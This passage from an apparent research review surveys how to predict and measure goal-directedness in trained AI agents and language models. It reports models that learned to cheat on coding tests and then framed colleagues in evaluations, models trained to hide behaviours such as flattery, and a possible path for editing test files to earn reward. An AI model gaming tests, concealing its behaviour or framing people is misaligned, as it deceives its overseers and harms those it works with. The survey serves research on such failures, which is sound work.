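Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such outcomes from the training history. Their agents moved through randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes, which they saw as images. Each training stage had one goal object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

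Brown and Young trained 298 agents, each on a different training pipeline, $\Omega$. A pipeline had one or two stages of 3 million steps each, and some stages added a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and ran each pair 100 times. These frequencies form the agent's induced preference function, $\hat\Pi_\Omega$. The task is to calculate a predicted preference function, $\Pi_\Omega$, from the description of the pipeline.

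Brown and Young first checked whether the preferences were consistent. They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, like a chess player's rating. In 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent reached the object with the higher score more often. Training did not require this consistency. The consistency is some evidence of goal-directedness, although an agent that simply reacted to certain colours and shapes could also be consistent.

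Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross pursued other crosses, while one trained on a red diamond pursued other red things. Agents often kept their goals from the first stage after the second. If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red and created less of a preference for the new shape.

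The predictive method, called latent policy gradients, represents each agent by ten numbers, $w$. An object with features $\phi$ has the value

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how easily agents learn to value each feature and how learning about one affects the others. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$\frac{e^{V(a)}}{e^{V(a)} + e^{V(b)} + 1}$$

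The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither. A training stage with goal $g$ and no distractor changes $w$ until $V(g)$ equals a constant, $1/\tau$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - V(g)}{\lVert S^T\phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi^{(g)}$$

Each stage starts from the $w$ that the previous stage produced, so early training can affect the final preferences. All the agents share the same $S$, $\tau$ and starting value. Together these contain 57 numbers, which Brown and Young fit to observed preferences.

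Putting their fitted numbers into these formulas gives the following predictions for a maze with a red cross and a blue diamond.

| Training | Red cross | Blue diamond | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 50% | 38% | 12% |

Both agents finish their training on the same task, but the model predicts that one will still often pursue its old goal. The real agent with that training history kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds.

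Brown and Young measure the error of a prediction by its KL divergence from the observed frequencies:

$$D(\hat\Pi \,\|\, \Pi) = \sum_k \hat\Pi_k \ln \frac{\hat\Pi_k}{\Pi_k}$$

The sum covers the three possible results, and a perfect prediction scores zero. If an agent's real frequencies were 80, 10 and 10 percent, a prediction of 54, 23 and 23 percent would score about 0.15, which is close to the method's average error on pipelines that were not used to fit it.

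| Method | Error on left-out pipelines | Error on two-stage pipelines after fitting only one-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |

The last column is the most relevant to a before-training test, since Brown and Young predicted the results of a kind of pipeline they hadn't used for fitting. Their error was half that of assuming equal probabilities. In a similar test, they fitted to pipelines without distractors and predicted the results of pipelines with them, with an error of 0.154.

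The method still misses a good deal of the agents' consistent preferences, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices achieve an error of 0.092. Including the order of the stages barely improves its predictions on left-out pipelines, even though order clearly affected some agents. Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per pipeline, and that the method treats the values of colour and shape as additive.

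The model is also limited because someone has to choose its features in advance. It has no variable for position, which was the CoinRun agent's goal. The numbers in $S$ also may not carry over even to a similar environment. Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, while Langosco and colleagues' agent chose colour over shape, even though both experiments used the same learning algorithm and trained agents on images of mazes.

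### Narrow training with wide effects

Possible goals are easy to list when they involve colours and shapes, but it is less clear what to list for a language model. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated tests. A developer who looked only at the coding reward might have predicted the cheating but not the other misbehaviour.

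In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, they trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those tricks worked. They ran this second stage twice for each model, with different random seeds. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards, overall and in a test called "frame colleague".

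| Model and run | Overall misalignment | "Frame colleague" |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Cheating didn't cause all of this misalignment, since Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where the tricks didn't work. Golechha and colleagues conclude that learning to cheat didn't consistently lead to broader misalignment. The runs that gave 65 and 39 percent had the same design apart from the seed, so a prediction based on the design could at best give a range.

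Developers with much more information have had similar trouble. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause of the misbehaviour. Its pre-release audits of trained models hadn't warned of misalignment that severe. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments explain why biased reasoning has since become less common in its models.

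### Rare functions that training might find

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, makes a much more general claim, that agentic functions are extremely rare among all functions but likely to emerge when developers train large models. Kapelko defines an agent as a "continuous representation" of accumulated experience that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity means seeking situations that the agent's model predicts badly, and empowerment is the measure that Wilson and colleagues also use. Agency is supposed to arise in a system that minimises

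$$A = \alpha L_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta L_{\text{empowerment}} + \gamma L_{\text{mesa}}$$

where the last term covers the system's other goals.

To estimate rarity, Kapelko describes a function by $n$ values between 0 and $M$, and counts it as agentic if every value is within $\epsilon$ of an ideal agentic function. The probability that a random function qualifies is about

$$\left(\frac{2\epsilon}{M}\right)^n$$

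With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $M = 1$ and $n = 10$, this is one in ten billion. But the same formula applies to any other target, including the ideal function for a spam filter. Kapelko accepts that the rarity is mostly a property of high-dimensional spaces.

The argument for emergence is that $A$ is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), so training can minimise it quickly, especially when only a few variables matter. Kapelko says the paper has shown both properties, but it contains an argument only for smoothness. That argument has a gap, because empowerment involves taking a maximum, and the maximum of two smooth functions can have a corner. For example, the maximum of $x$ and $-x$ is $|x|$, which has a corner at zero. The formula also seems to have a sign error, since a system that minimised $A$ with a positive $\beta$ would reduce its own empowerment.

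Even if these problems were fixed, the conclusion would still be unsupported. Developers train systems to earn reward or predict text, not to minimise $A$, and Kapelko doesn't show that getting better at those tasks makes $A$ smaller. The paper reports no experiments, and Kapelko concedes that its definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

Kapelko is right that a type of function can be rare among all functions and still be a likely result of training, because training doesn't pick functions at random. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues' argument for the Scientist AI needs a premise about training. Hubinger and colleagues' conditions are a better starting point for predicting agency, because they concern what training rewards and what a network can learn.

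### Small training runs as a test

A developer could also train a small version of the system and see what it pursues. Brown and Young's results are encouraging because simple training pipelines helped predict the results of more complicated ones. But they used the same network, with 4.8 million parameters, throughout, so their experiment tests prediction across training histories and doesn't test whether a small system predicts a larger one.

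Golechha and colleagues compared models of different sizes, and the small models were a poor guide to the large ones. Training on the invented documents alone significantly increased misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, but not in the smaller model of either family. When they combined the documents with prompts that described the tricks, misalignment rose in GPT-OSS 20B but fell in GPT-OSS 120B.

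Small training runs may also show less planning than larger ones would. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model with 1,000 situations, a run with a hundredth of the optimisation power supports only a tenth as much search. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a study by Wu and colleagues that found little information about later words in the internal activations of small language models, and somewhat more in those of larger models. Representing later words is much less than planning, but the difference suggests that a small model can lack an ability that a larger one has.

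Small runs are therefore better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a small agent runs past the coin, the developer knows that the environment permits the wrong goal and can vary the coin's position during training. If it collects the coin, a larger agent might still learn a different goal. To use small runs as a test before training a larger system, researchers would have to train systems of several sizes with several seeds each, record predictions for the next size up, and count how often the predictions were wrong. None of these studies reports such an error rate.

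## Measuring goal-directedness in trained language models

A developer who predicts what a system will pursue has to check the prediction after training. Brown and Young could do this by counting how many of their maze agents reached each object first. Language models are harder to check because they take most of their goals from instructions, may lack the skill to achieve them, and may write plans that don't determine what they do.

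### Willingness and ability

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate willingness from ability by counting only unused ability as a lack of goal-directedness. Their measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's total reward on the task, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same relevant abilities as the model. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

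The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. A reading of a 9 cm block is typically wrong by about 0.9 cm, and averaging four readings halves the error.

The researchers tested how well a model can measure by asking it to state one block's height as a separate sub-task, and they recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated towers show what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully during the whole task as in the sub-task.

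Here is an illustration with four blocks and two invented models. The two tallest blocks would make a tower of 17 cm on average.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks chosen at random | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Tower predicted from measuring ability | 16.8 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Tower actually built | 16.4 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Model A builds the taller tower, but model B scores higher for goal-directedness because it makes full use of its measuring ability, even though that ability is weaker than A's. MEG can't make this distinction because it doesn't correct for ability.

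Three other tasks require more planning. In one, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The sub-tasks are to list possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. In another, the model also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. In the last task, the model also isn't given the heights.

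The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them.

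The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the shortfalls, because the Gemini models did better when the researchers took them through the sub-tasks one by one in a single conversation than when they did the whole task, with a few exceptions.

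Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers only a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level predicted from its measuring ability.

The models ranked similarly across the four tasks. The ranking also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait, though all the tasks use blocks.

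The score has two weaknesses as a check on predictions about a model's goals. First, it covers only the goal given in the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge. Developers train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those aims instead. Second, a model that made equally little effort on the sub-tasks and the whole task would score 1, because its sub-task results would underestimate its ability.

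### When a model can't combine what it knows

The measure also assumes that a model that can do every part of a task can also combine them, but more recent evidence suggests that combining them can be a separate skill. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 17 fast systems, which choose from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning, with GPT-6.1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The tests used 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web browsing and other settings. Each system chose the next action and separately answered factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked.

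GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88 percent of situations. In 85 percent of the situations where it chose incorrectly, it had answered every factual question correctly. This share ranged from 73 to 85 percent across the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1.

When a model answers questions about a situation correctly but then acts wrongly, the questions may have left out something important, so the error doesn't prove that the model failed at choosing. Li and colleagues therefore also generated situations in which the correct answers determine the right action. Some models answered every question correctly and always chose the right action when they saw only the relevant facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to extract the facts and choose in one step. A short program that combined the models' own answers picked the right action at least 96 percent of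 the time.

The block-building measure would count this shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness, even though the models seem to lack the skill of combining facts. The problem is probably smaller for models that reason in writing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues read their models' reasoning and found that it nearly always contained the right general approach, although the models needed a hint that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best.

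### Detecting how a policy arose

Xu and Rivera instead treat goal-directedness as a sign of how a policy arose. In 2024, they also tested their classifiers in Taxi, a small simulated world in which a taxi picks up and drops off passengers. They trained 50 policies on random rewards in every state and another 50 on rewards concentrated in about 1 percent of states. The classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart.

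Xu and Rivera then damaged some competent policies by changing the action in 70 to 80 of the 500 states, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The rating also stayed the same when they swapped every action for its opposite, such as north for south. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting something simpler, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was.

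Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier had learned to recognise training on one random token per text. It also classified a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers as sparsely trained, with about 66 percent accuracy. Xu and Rivera call this result tentative. It fits the earlier objection that the classifier detects traces of the training method, since preference training also gives the model only one signal per text.

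A classifier that scores a model by how it was trained is useless for checking a before-training test. Suppose a developer predicts that sparse rewards will produce a goal-directed model, and the classifier then gives the model a high score because it detects sparse rewards. The prediction and the measurement would agree even if sparse rewards had no effect on goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera warn that a classifier shouldn't assume a link between training and goal-directedness when that link is what they want to test.

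### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Raghu Arghal, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, February 2026) compares a model's behaviour with its internal activations. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moves through a grid towards a goal square and sees the whole grid as text at each step. The researchers used fully visible grids because models did badly when part of the grid was hidden. Even the more advanced GPT-5.1 kept returning to squares it had already visited, which made it hard to distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness.

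Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. This suggests that it was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. A developer who measured only success would have missed this tendency. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

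The result is also hard to place on a simple scale. On the scale Lassiter and Bent describe, a system scores 1 for purpose if it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and 2 if it keeps the goal throughout a single context. GPT-OSS-20B kept its goal but made detours that did nothing to advance it. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether an agent's action changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes. The researchers fix the expected action in advance so they can't reinterpret a failure afterwards.

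### Maps and plans inside the model

To find out what the model represented internally, Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read the content of each square from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, on average less than two steps away, but often missed walls. The overall accuracy of the map decoded by the probes fell from 75 to 60 percent after the model had reasoned about its next move.

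The researchers also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves together. It predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time from activations recorded after the reasoning, and 42 percent of the time from activations recorded beforehand. But it got all of the first five moves right more often from the earlier activations, at 7.3 percent. Random guessing would achieve 0.1 percent, though this is a low baseline because moves in a grid often repeat.

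The internal evidence broadly supports the behavioural evidence, since the model's activations contain information about the goal and the route, and its moves usually lead to the goal. The two conflict over why the model makes mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model's activations. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model often pursued the goal competently using a wrong map. Li and colleagues found the opposite in other models, where most errors followed a correct reading of the situation.

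Several details weaken the wrong-map explanation. About 87 percent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded map. In the smallest grids, 87 percent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so the probe often seems to have misread the model. Some moves may also match the decoded map by coincidence. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a mistaken move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map.

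Accepting several possible positions for the model and the goal made the decoded maps fit more of its moves. The researchers take this as a sign that the model acts under uncertainty. That may be true, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

Arghal and colleagues also took activations from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Copying them at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even where the probes had found the map. Copying them at every layer did change the move, but doing this for the text that describes the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread across layers. By contrast, Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent in the much smaller Sokoban network by changing the plan in one layer.

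*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. It also recommends letting the whole interaction continue after an intervention, because one changed action alters the situation for every later decision. A decoded plan is therefore a reason to suspect that a model has a goal, but it can't by itself confirm a prediction about that goal.

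### Written plans and repeated runs

What models write about their goals may also be evidence of goal-directedness. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 written plans from games of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 percent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 percent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 percent. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective, compared with 4.1 on other turns.

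This doesn't show that mentioning the goal helped. Most of those plans were Gemini's, so the comparison is largely between Gemini and its rivals. Gemini also mentioned the goal more often as its territory grew, and having more territory may make further conquest easier. These figures also don't show that GPT-5.1 almost never pursued victory.

Any measurement also has to cope with models that behave differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between runs:

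$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose two models write code that has to pass ten tests, and each fails 30 percent of them on average. One model always fails the same three tests, so its errors are entirely bias and its incoherence is 0. The other has a 30 percent chance of failing each test on every run, so its squared bias is 0.09 per test, its variance is 0.21, and its incoherence is $0.21/0.30 = 0.7$.

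In tests of three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and its answer changed almost every time. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal should produce bias, so these results suggest that such a goal explained a smaller share of the errors on longer tasks. But missing knowledge can also make a model repeat the same mistake, so bias doesn't prove that the model has a wrong goal.

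Hägele and colleagues generally used at least 30 samples per question. A developer who checked a prediction with one long run could easily mistake chance behaviour for a goal, or miss a goal that the model pursues only some of the time.

### Checking the measurements themselves

An imperfect measurement can still be a useful standard if its error rate is known. Suppose a before-training test gives the right yes-or-no verdict with probability $t$, the later measurement is right with probability $s$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

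$$P(\text{agree}) = ts + (1-t)(1-s)$$

If the test is right 90 percent of the time, the measurement is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, or 74 percent, of cases. A developer who treated the measurement as perfect would conclude that the test was wrong 26 percent of the time rather than 10 percent. A developer who knew the measurement's accuracy, $s$, could correct for this. Errors that aren't independent are more dangerous, because two methods that respond to the same irrelevant feature of training can agree almost all the time and both be wrong.

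To estimate $s$, researchers need models whose goals they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing these. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. A language model acting as investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

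The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of investigations when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent when it also had the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools that read or changed internal activations did worse than the prompt generator. A stronger investigator might do better.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The investigator found behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing the behaviour than in models trained on examples of it. This complicates the correction above, because a before-training test compares training designs, and the measurement may be more accurate for some designs than for others. A deliberately implanted behaviour may also be easier or harder to find than a goal that arises unintentionally.

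Behavioural and internal evidence therefore don't yet agree well enough to settle whether a language model has a particular goal, but they can be used to test narrower predictions. For example, a developer could predict how often a model will make a detour for a useless key, then count the detours over many runs. To confirm that a model has a goal, researchers would need to find an internal change that redirects its behaviour in new situations as well as in those where they found the change.

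## Applying the criteria to the same systems and to a training plan

Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that intuitions can play roughly the same role in philosophy as experimental data do in science, so a definition of agency should agree with them in simple cases. Hardly anyone would call a rock an agent, but most people would probably use the word for an AI system that writes software on its own for a week.

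The table applies five definitions to a rock that happens to fit a pipe, a thermostat, a frozen policy that plays a board game, a text predictor (a language model that has learned only to predict the next word and has no tools), and a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor. "S" marks a verdict given by the researchers who proposed the definition, and "I" marks one inferred from it.

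| System | Better predicted by a goal than by a mechanism | MEG | Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Optimising system | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | device (I) | zero, if its size is fixed (I) | no (S) | no (I) | no (I) |
| Thermostat | borderline (S) | maximum (I) | alone, no; with the process that created it, yes (S) | yes, with the heater and room (I) | no (I) |
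| Frozen game-playing policy | agent (S) | high for winning (I) | generally no (S) | yes, with the game (I) | depends on the network (I) |
| Text predictor | agent (I) | zero for effects on the world (I) | no (I) | no (I) | unknown (I) |
| Language model with tools | agent (I) | high when it succeeds (I) | yes, for many changes (I) | yes, with the computer it works on (I) | plausible if it compares written plans (I) |

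The rock's MEG score depends on how the observer models it. A rock that can only be one size has no options, so it can't score more than $\ln 1 = 0$. Suppose an observer instead treats the rock's size as a decision with ten possible values, only one of which stops the flow. The rock always has that value, so by MacDermott and colleagues' proposition about uniquely optimal policies, it gets the maximum score of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. The causal definition avoids this problem because the rock doesn't adapt.

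The definitions classify the thermostat differently for two reasons. Orseau et al. and MEG use different baselines, and Kenton et al. and Flint draw the thermostat's boundary in different places.

The disagreement about the game-playing policy is more substantial, because the policy would probably keep playing the same way if the rules changed. Someone who plans to use a system only in familiar conditions can reasonably ignore this and prefer Orseau and colleagues' definition.

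The text predictor fails the causal criterion. Kenton and colleagues require that a decision respond to changes in what actions do, and that it stop responding to them when it has no effects of its own. If a story says that two buttons have swapped effects, the predictor will write a different continuation, which looks like adaptation, but it would write the same continuation if nobody ever read it. An experimenter could test the tool-using model similarly by telling it that its commands no longer do anything. A model that chose commands only for their results should become indifferent between them, while one that imitated a diligent engineer might carry on as before.

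The tool-using model probably counts as an agent under all five definitions, but every verdict in that row is an inference. Its MEG score depends on whether the utility function can take instructions into account, because the model gets its goal from them. Suppose it receives task A half the time and task B half the time, and always does what it is told. If utility can depend only on which task gets done, the model scores zero, since no fixed preference between A and B predicts its choices. If utility can also depend on the instruction, the model scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that the target variables for such a system should include its instructions. A plain "yes" also hides differences between models, since most of those tested in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* were not fully goal-directed.

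### Two training plans

Suppose a developer is comparing two plans. Under Plan A, the developer trains a language model with 200 billion parameters to predict the next word in 20 trillion tokens of text. Under Plan B, the developer further trains the finished model by reinforcement learning on software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a week. The model uses tools and receives a reward when its code passes a set of tests.

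| Criterion | Input it needs | Does the input exist before training? | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal against mechanism | record of behaviour, environment, candidate goals | no record | agent, if the best policy stands in for the trained one | agent, on the same condition |
| MEG | policy or recorded runs, and an environment in which to try policies | environment only | zero for effects on the world | high for passing tests, if the best policy stands in |
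| Causal definition, training process | knowledge of how training would respond to changes | mostly | agent | agent |
| Causal definition, trained model | experiments on the model | no | no answer | no answer |
| Optimising system | finished system and ways to disturb it | no | no answer | no answer |
| Internal search | the network's internals | no | no verdict, some reasons to expect search | no verdict, more reasons |
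| Incentive diagram | causal diagram of the training set-up | yes | incentive to affect only the score | possible incentives to affect the code, and the tests if it can reach them |
| Long-term planning agent | training method and time horizon | yes | exempt as an imitator | covered, if a week counts as long-term |
| Training compute | size of the model and of the training run | yes | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations | somewhat more |

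The best policy is a poor substitute in the first row because the developer finds it by choosing a goal and working out how best to achieve it. We should therefore expect that goal to predict the policy well. The exception is a task that a simple reaction solves perfectly, but neither plan involves one.

The incentive diagram distinguishes the plans better. Under Plan A, the text already exists when the model predicts it, so no path leads from a prediction to anything except its score. This would change if the developer later trained the model on web pages that its own earlier output had influenced. Under Plan B, the path is

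$$\text{commands} \to \text{code} \to \text{test results} \to \text{reward}$$

If the test files are on the same computer, a second path runs through the files, and the model might earn reward by editing them. The developer can remove that path by running the tests on a separate machine. The diagram still can't show whether the trained model will try to edit the files.

Under the causal definition, the training process is classified the same way in both plans, as nearly any learning algorithm would be. To classify the trained model, the developer needs to find out whether it would issue different commands if those commands had different effects. The developer can't run that experiment yet, though this doesn't weaken the definition as a theory. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers can also use their experiments as thought experiments, but to complete one, the developer would already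 have to know how the trained model would respond.

The compute figure is easy to calculate, and both plans exceed the European Union's threshold, but the figure is almost unrelated to whether the model will pursue a goal.

### Carey's objection and Everitt's replies

In the discussion accompanying Kenton and colleagues' summary, Ryan Carey objected that the causal definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents. He argued that the definition works well once someone has sorted the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. But applying it to a physical system requires knowing what counts as the policy and which of the policy's causes represent the system's influence on the world. Those causes must be representations inside the system, because an action's future effects can't influence the choice that produced them. Carey asked how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle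 must be before it counts as such a representation, and doubted that these questions have objectively right answers.

Tom Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on this division of variables and pointed to the paper's example of an algorithm that repeatedly pulls levers. In that example, the division follows from the repetition, since the mechanisms are the variables that stay fixed within a round but can change between rounds.

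Everitt's answer works well for Plan B's training process. Each attempt at a task is a round, the commands and test results are ordinary variables, and the policy changes from one round to the next. It works less well for the trained model, because a frozen model that spends a week on one task goes through a single long round, and the set-up does not determine which parts of its notes and reasoning count as its policy. Carey's objection therefore seems strongest for the trained model, which is the system the developer most wants to classify.

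When another reader asked about the cost of computation, Everitt replied that practical algorithms were "almost irrelevant" because the main aim was conceptual clarity. He was conceding that the procedure isn't yet a practical test. In the MEG paper, MacDermott and Everitt, who worked on both papers, also describe the earlier algorithm as theoretical and not something people can apply in practice.

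### The cost of finding an agent

Zachary Kenton answered the same question with a rough estimate of $O(N^2)$ for $N$ variables, which counts only the pairs.

The algorithm in the paper is much slower than that. For each ordered pair of variables, its inner loop goes through every setting of all the other variables, and stops early only if it finds a difference. If every variable has two possible values, the number of comparisons in the worst case is

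$$N(N-1)\,2^{N-2}$$

| Variables | Pairs | Comparisons in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 480 |
| 20 | 380 | about 100 million |
| 40 | 1,560 | about $4.3 \times 10^{14}$ |

Stopping early often doesn't help, because the algorithm must try every setting to rule out an arrow, and 23 of the 30 pairs in the mouse-on-ice example have no arrow.

The correctness theorem assumes that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule connecting a variable to its causes. For a two-valued variable with $m$ two-valued causes, there are $2^{2^m}$ such rules, which is 4 for one cause, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five. Mechanism variables usually have far more than two settings, so they allow even more rules. Each comparison also needs enough trials to estimate two probability distributions. In Plan B, every change to a mechanism that the training process is supposed to learn about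 would require another training run.

Kenton and colleagues mention faster algorithms, which usually require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number, and expected this to change how many agents the procedure finds but not whether it finds any. The paper makes the more cautious claim that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds any agents.

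The predictive measures have a different bottleneck, which is finding the best actions for each goal. Once these are known, comparing the goals in Orseau and colleagues' gridworld takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of steps, or 400 operations for four goals and 100 steps. Allowing the goal to change multiplies this by 50, because the method then tries 50 levels of competence. Finding the best actions is easy in a small grid, but for a week of software engineering it would mean solving the problem that the developer is training the model to solve.

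### Five demands on a definition

Shimi and two collaborators drew five demands from what others had written about goal-directedness, without endorsing them all:

1. Not every utility function can count as a goal.
2. A goal should explain and predict the system's behaviour better than a mechanical account does, and this advantage should grow with goal-directedness.
3. A more goal-directed system should adapt better to changes in its environment.
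4. It should take account of consequences further in the future.
5. It needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should pursue that goal.

The fourth demand comes almost entirely from AI safety, where many of the feared outcomes involve long-term plans. A thermostat or a hungry mouse can have a goal without looking far ahead.

MEG and the causal definition each meet only some of the demands. MEG meets the first if the observer keeps the system's own actions out of the utility function, but it compares a goal-based account of behaviour with chance rather than with a mechanical account, and it doesn't measure adaptation. The causal definition uses adaptation as its only criterion, but it gives only a yes or no answer, so it can't meet demands that some quantity increase with goal-directedness. Neither definition requires foresight.

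One reader objected to collecting demands from the literature and proposed looking instead for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. If no such definition exists, the reader would conclude that the arguments are wrong. Shimi replied that proving that none exists looks extremely hard, so it is better to formalise what people already mean and then see whether the arguments hold. Either approach could produce a definition that someone with only a training plan can't use, because a definition could meet all five demands and support every argument about risk, yet require a finished system.

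### One number or several

MacDermott and colleagues count it as an advantage of MEG that it gives a degree instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which suits Dennett's view that agency comes gradually. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that even a degree is too simple, because one system can be more of an agent in one respect and less in another. Dung uses five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is minimal if attributing a goal helps to predict the system. It is high if the system calculates the value of possible outcomes and chooses between actions accordingly.
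- Autonomy is the extent to which the system functions without someone else's intentional intervention.
- Efficacy is the extent to which its behaviour affects the world directly.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time.
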